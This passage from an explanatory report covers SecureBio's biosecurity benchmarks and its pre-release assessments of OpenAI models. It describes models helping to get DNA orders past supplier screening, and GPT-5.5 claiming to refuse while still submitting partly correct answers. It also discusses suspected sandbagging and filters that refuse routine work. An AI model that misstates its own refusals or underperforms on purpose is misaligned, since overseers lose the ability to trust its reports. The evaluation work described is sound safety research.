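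Wintermute and colleagues conclude that current filters react to surface wording. Part of their evidence is that combinations which refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. This correlation isn't strong evidence, because the same pattern would appear if some developers were just stricter than others. The higher refusal rate on legitimate tasks supports their conclusion better.

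They hope that agents will eventually examine the biology before deciding. When they asked models to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small and comes from few unblocked runs. In a later, more encouraging LatchBio test, an updated version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model LatchBio had tested, mainly because of the model's own judgement rather than its filters.

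### Who uses BioTIER

SecureBio offers BioTIER on request to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, but there is little public evidence that developers use it. The clearest example is SecureBio's own assessment of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026. The pre-release model answered benign prompts about as well as GPT-5.4 and refused fewer hazardous ones. SecureBio drew no conclusion about the public version because OpenAI had switched off the filters for the test, while GPT-5.4 had been scored with filters on.

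SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. These lists may overlap with BioTIER's categories, but Mueller and Donoughe do not name the benchmark when they describe that work. SecureBio also uses the refusal set internally to help decide what to withhold from its published assessments. Outside the companies, *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites BioTIER as part of its policy background. That paper examines models' internal activity for signs of how deep a refusal goes.

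### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Specialists cannot write the answer key for a capability test that is beyond them, and the experiment-prediction benchmark that Peneder's profile on The Org mentions would address this problem. BioTIER doesn't have it, because specialists can still say which questions a model should refuse even if the model knows more biology than they do.

Donoughe proposes checking a model's predictions against new experiments. This is one way to test models on tasks that are too hard for people to do but that people can still check. Another is to ask for a new mathematical proof. Biology suits this approach because living systems are complicated enough to raise endless questions.

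A model that correctly disagrees with the specialists loses marks on the Virology Capabilities Test but would gain them on a test of experiment prediction. Specialists could still make their own predictions, which would preserve an expert baseline.

Scoring would take some care. If 80% of the experiments in a test found no effect, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score 80%. If chance variation in the laboratory also made one result in ten differ from the usual result, a model that always predicted the usual result would score 90%, only ten points higher. A useful benchmark would need experiments with less predictable outcomes, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. The results would also have to stay unpublished until the test, since the model could otherwise have been trained on them.

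Donoughe concedes that this method cannot judge new theories or research directions, so even a well-designed test would leave them out. A model could predict experimental results better than any biologist and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, or the reverse.

He describes SecureBio's early work on prediction as promising but gives no results. Mueller places the "superhuman science" projects under Jon Sanders and doesn't name Peneder or a benchmark. SecureBio does not appear to have published an experiment-prediction benchmark, so there are no scores to assess and no author list to help judge Peneder's contribution.

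## Agent tasks and assessments of models before release

An agentic benchmark gives a model a goal and tools, such as a programming environment and web search, and lets it carry out the steps by itself. This tests a series of decisions that depend on earlier ones, as in a research project, whereas a written question tests only one. Mueller and Donoughe explain that SecureBio built several of these benchmarks to move from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it adds to anyone's ability to cause harm.

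Agent tasks also reveal failures that questions miss. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its biologists found the model's biological reasoning strong, but the model sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a Python script.

### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents three tasks that correspond to some of the steps a person might take to obtain a hazardous DNA sequence.

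| Task | What the agent must do | Experts' mean score | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Design short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a standard method would join into a longer sequence | 33% (12 experts) | 70–100% |
| Screening Evasion | Get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | 22% (13 experts) | 39–78% (four models) |
| Liquid Handling Robot | Write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA | 20% (9 experts) | 51–100% |

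A program checks each submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They tested four Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The scores are corrected for refusals.

The biologists recruited for the expert baseline had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one, and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours in total.

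Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on every task. This claim needs qualifying for Screening Evasion, where three models refused every request and a fourth refused more than 90%. Of the four models with a usable score on that task, Claude Sonnet 4 only narrowly beat the median, outscoring seven of the 13 experts.

The median expert's score was also easy to beat, at least on Fragment Design. The 12 experts averaged 33% there. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% but outscored only seven of them, so the other five must have scored about 75% or more. For the mean to be 33%, the remaining seven must have averaged only a few percent, which puts the median expert close to zero.

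Liu and colleagues suggest this is because they set the tasks as coding problems, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. Some of the experts made programming errors despite their experience, and Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised the experts' scores. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents outperform many biologists at biology done in code, but much weaker evidence that they know more biology. The coding advantage still matters for misuse, because a person with a capable agent wouldn't need to write the code.

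Models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems. None of the four models with scores did better on Screening Evasion than on either of the other tasks, which is consistent with that interpretation.

### What the robot experiment showed

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a robot program written by a model would work on a real robot. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time. A human assistant gave it the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and told it which wells held which materials and how concentrated the DNA was. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program.

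The assistant then tried to run the program unchanged. If it failed to start, the assistant passed the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. Most errors were wrong equipment names or commands for the robot's gripper. Once a program ran, nobody altered it. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, which Liu and colleagues confirmed by sequencing.

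The model did better with the real robot than in the simulated version of the task. In simulation, it didn't always check its own work, although it had the software to do so. With the robot, the human assistant kept sending error messages back to the model until the program ran. A benchmark score may therefore underestimate what a model can do when someone keeps relaying error messages to it, even if that person can't fix the code.

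The experiment shows that a model could turn written instructions and a picture into a working laboratory procedure, but not that it could plan a project or fix an experiment that failed for biological reasons. The kit came with the manufacturer's positive-control DNA, so the chemistry should have worked if the robot moved the right liquids. The experiment also had no comparison with a person working without the model, so it doesn't measure uplift.

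### ABLE and ReproBAIT

ABLE tests whether an agent can use specialised biological AI tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold3, to redesign a protein for a dual-use purpose. In one task the agent plans the work, and in the other eight it carries out parts of it, from finding the protein's structure to choosing the best new designs. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three of the nine tasks. Scoring relies on reference answers, rubrics and predictions by other software, so a high score doesn't show that the designed protein would work in a laboratory.

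In ReproBAIT, an agent reads the scientific paper describing a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild it. The agent's score is the percentage of the original tool's published performance that the rebuilt version reaches. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on average in June 2026. If agents become reliable at this, scientists will get useful tools more easily, but withholding a risky tool's code will offer less protection when its methods are published.

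### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. A "railfree" version, with neither model-level safeguards nor system-level classifiers for biology, shows what someone might get by defeating every protection. Versions with only the classifiers switched off show whether the model itself refuses. Versions with full production safeguards show what an ordinary user would get.

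Safeguards can greatly change a model's score without changing its knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, which it offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

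SecureBio's main finding about GPT-6.2 Astra came from Advanced Screening Evasion, which tests whether an agent will help get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks, and how well it can do so. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request, but the first pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio says that this may lower the direct risk, but that the help could still be applied to a hazardous sequence.

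After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. In the versions with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user of the early version would have got nothing from these requests. The weakness was in the model's own refusals, which matter if somebody gets around the classifiers with a jailbreak or if OpenAI disables them for a trusted customer.

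This is probably the clearest public example of SecureBio's testing leading a developer to change a model before release. It doesn't show how broad the fix was. A developer can train a model to recognise just the kind of request that exposed the failure, and the model could then get a perfect score on the same benchmark. SecureBio generally keeps some tasks private from every outside party, which would help to detect a narrow fix.

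The assessment found no comparable jump in the model's capabilities. The railfree version scored 69.8% on Advanced Screening Evasion, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. Across the ReproBAIT tasks, it reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of published performance, exceeding the published results on some tasks. Its results on the written questions were mixed.

### How the earlier assessments compare

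SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and tested two checkpoints (versions saved during development) with OpenAI's biology filters off. The model itself still refused so often on ABLE that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its abilities there. Access to railfree versions of later models largely removed this obstacle.

The GPT-5.5 assessment also showed that counting stated refusals can make a model look safer than it is. The model partly or completely refused 23% of the Screening Evasion requests in ABC-Bench, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On ABLE's planning task, it said in every run that it was refusing, but then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

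Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. One model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the biologist pointed it out. The biologists judged that the refusals probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, so it did not determine whether a determined user could get more help.

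OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the next flagship assessment after GPT-5.6 Sol's. The railfree version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of published performance on ReproBAIT, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio's earlier figure of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not a suitable comparison. On Advanced Screening Evasion, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on the 72.6% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol's railfree version, but it gave the first response SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts questioned whether that response was efficient and reliable enough to work in practice.

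Eight weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected one of its results. On 30 October it lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not, as Infobae reports.

### How developers use the results

OpenAI rates biological risk as High if a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The rating is Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High.

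The Virology Capabilities Test is one of four tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether to classify a model as High. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%, or 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. Since o3 had already scored 43.8% in 2025, passing this threshold does little to distinguish a new flagship from the last one. GPT-6 Astra also passed two of the other three tests, both of which OpenAI may retire because models are now close to the limit of what the tests can measure.

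OpenAI based its decision that the model was not Critical mainly on other evidence. In four tests, a model predicts the results of biological experiments, and at least three of the tests use unpublished data. This resembles the method Donoughe proposes for models that have surpassed the experts, but the data came from companies and academics other than SecureBio. GPT-6 Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest in predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, with a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

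The card includes SecureBio's agent results as an external evaluation but gives no separate threshold for them. The results may have influenced OpenAI's judgement, but a reader can't tell what result would have changed it.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High as well, again using a wide range of evidence. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether the model can predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments support, and a Sequitur Research simulation of laboratory work lasting several weeks. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version without guardrails. They found it weak at combining known biology into anything new.

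In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Sequitur found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and some of OpenAI's own scores fell slightly. He suspects that the model detected it was being tested and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra make this possibility worth taking seriously. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a set of hazardous-knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging. But the tests showed only that the model could underperform when instructed, not that it tended to do so unprompted. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are also roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a model hiding hazardous skills, because the model improved on virology and dangerous pathogens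 and got worse on routine molecular biology.

Anthropic's use of SecureBio's agent tasks is less visible. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 and OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models as including ABC-Bench tasks. These citations show that a company ran a task, but not how much weight it gave the result.

### How independent the assessments are

SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of its models, which is useful because a poorly configured test would understate their capabilities. OpenAI controls which versions SecureBio can test and when.

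SecureBio's main commitments come from AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which SecureBio is a member. To meet the standard, SecureBio says it requests model versions without safeguards, discloses which versions it received, and states publicly if its access was inadequate. Under SecureBio's own rules against gaming, developers may not train on its tests, and they don't see the solutions or individual task scores for the private tests it runs itself.

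SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against that standard. Readers can check the review's specific claims, but it isn't an outside audit.

Critics of testing before release argue that evaluators often get too little time or access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that testers sometimes face significant time constraints, and gives this as another reason for developers to publish more detail. On cybersecurity, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains more sharply that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word that they worked. AISI again reported limited time when it tested how easily GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could be monitored.

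The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment addresses part of this criticism. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, compared with one week of access to GPT-5.5, and it tested the updated versions before launch. But this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had rejected the finding, SecureBio could have published it but had no power to delay the release. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the model's public release, so outsiders could not use the summary to question the launch beforehand.

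Payments are disclosed less fully than SecureBio's rules suggest. The GPT-5.5 report, which came out before SecureBio published the rules, does not say whether OpenAI paid, and neither does the public summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment.

SecureBio's accounts of those two assessments also describe the assessors' expertise without naming anyone, so they don't show whether Peneder was involved. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu et al. thank him and eight colleagues for discussions and feedback on the manuscript.
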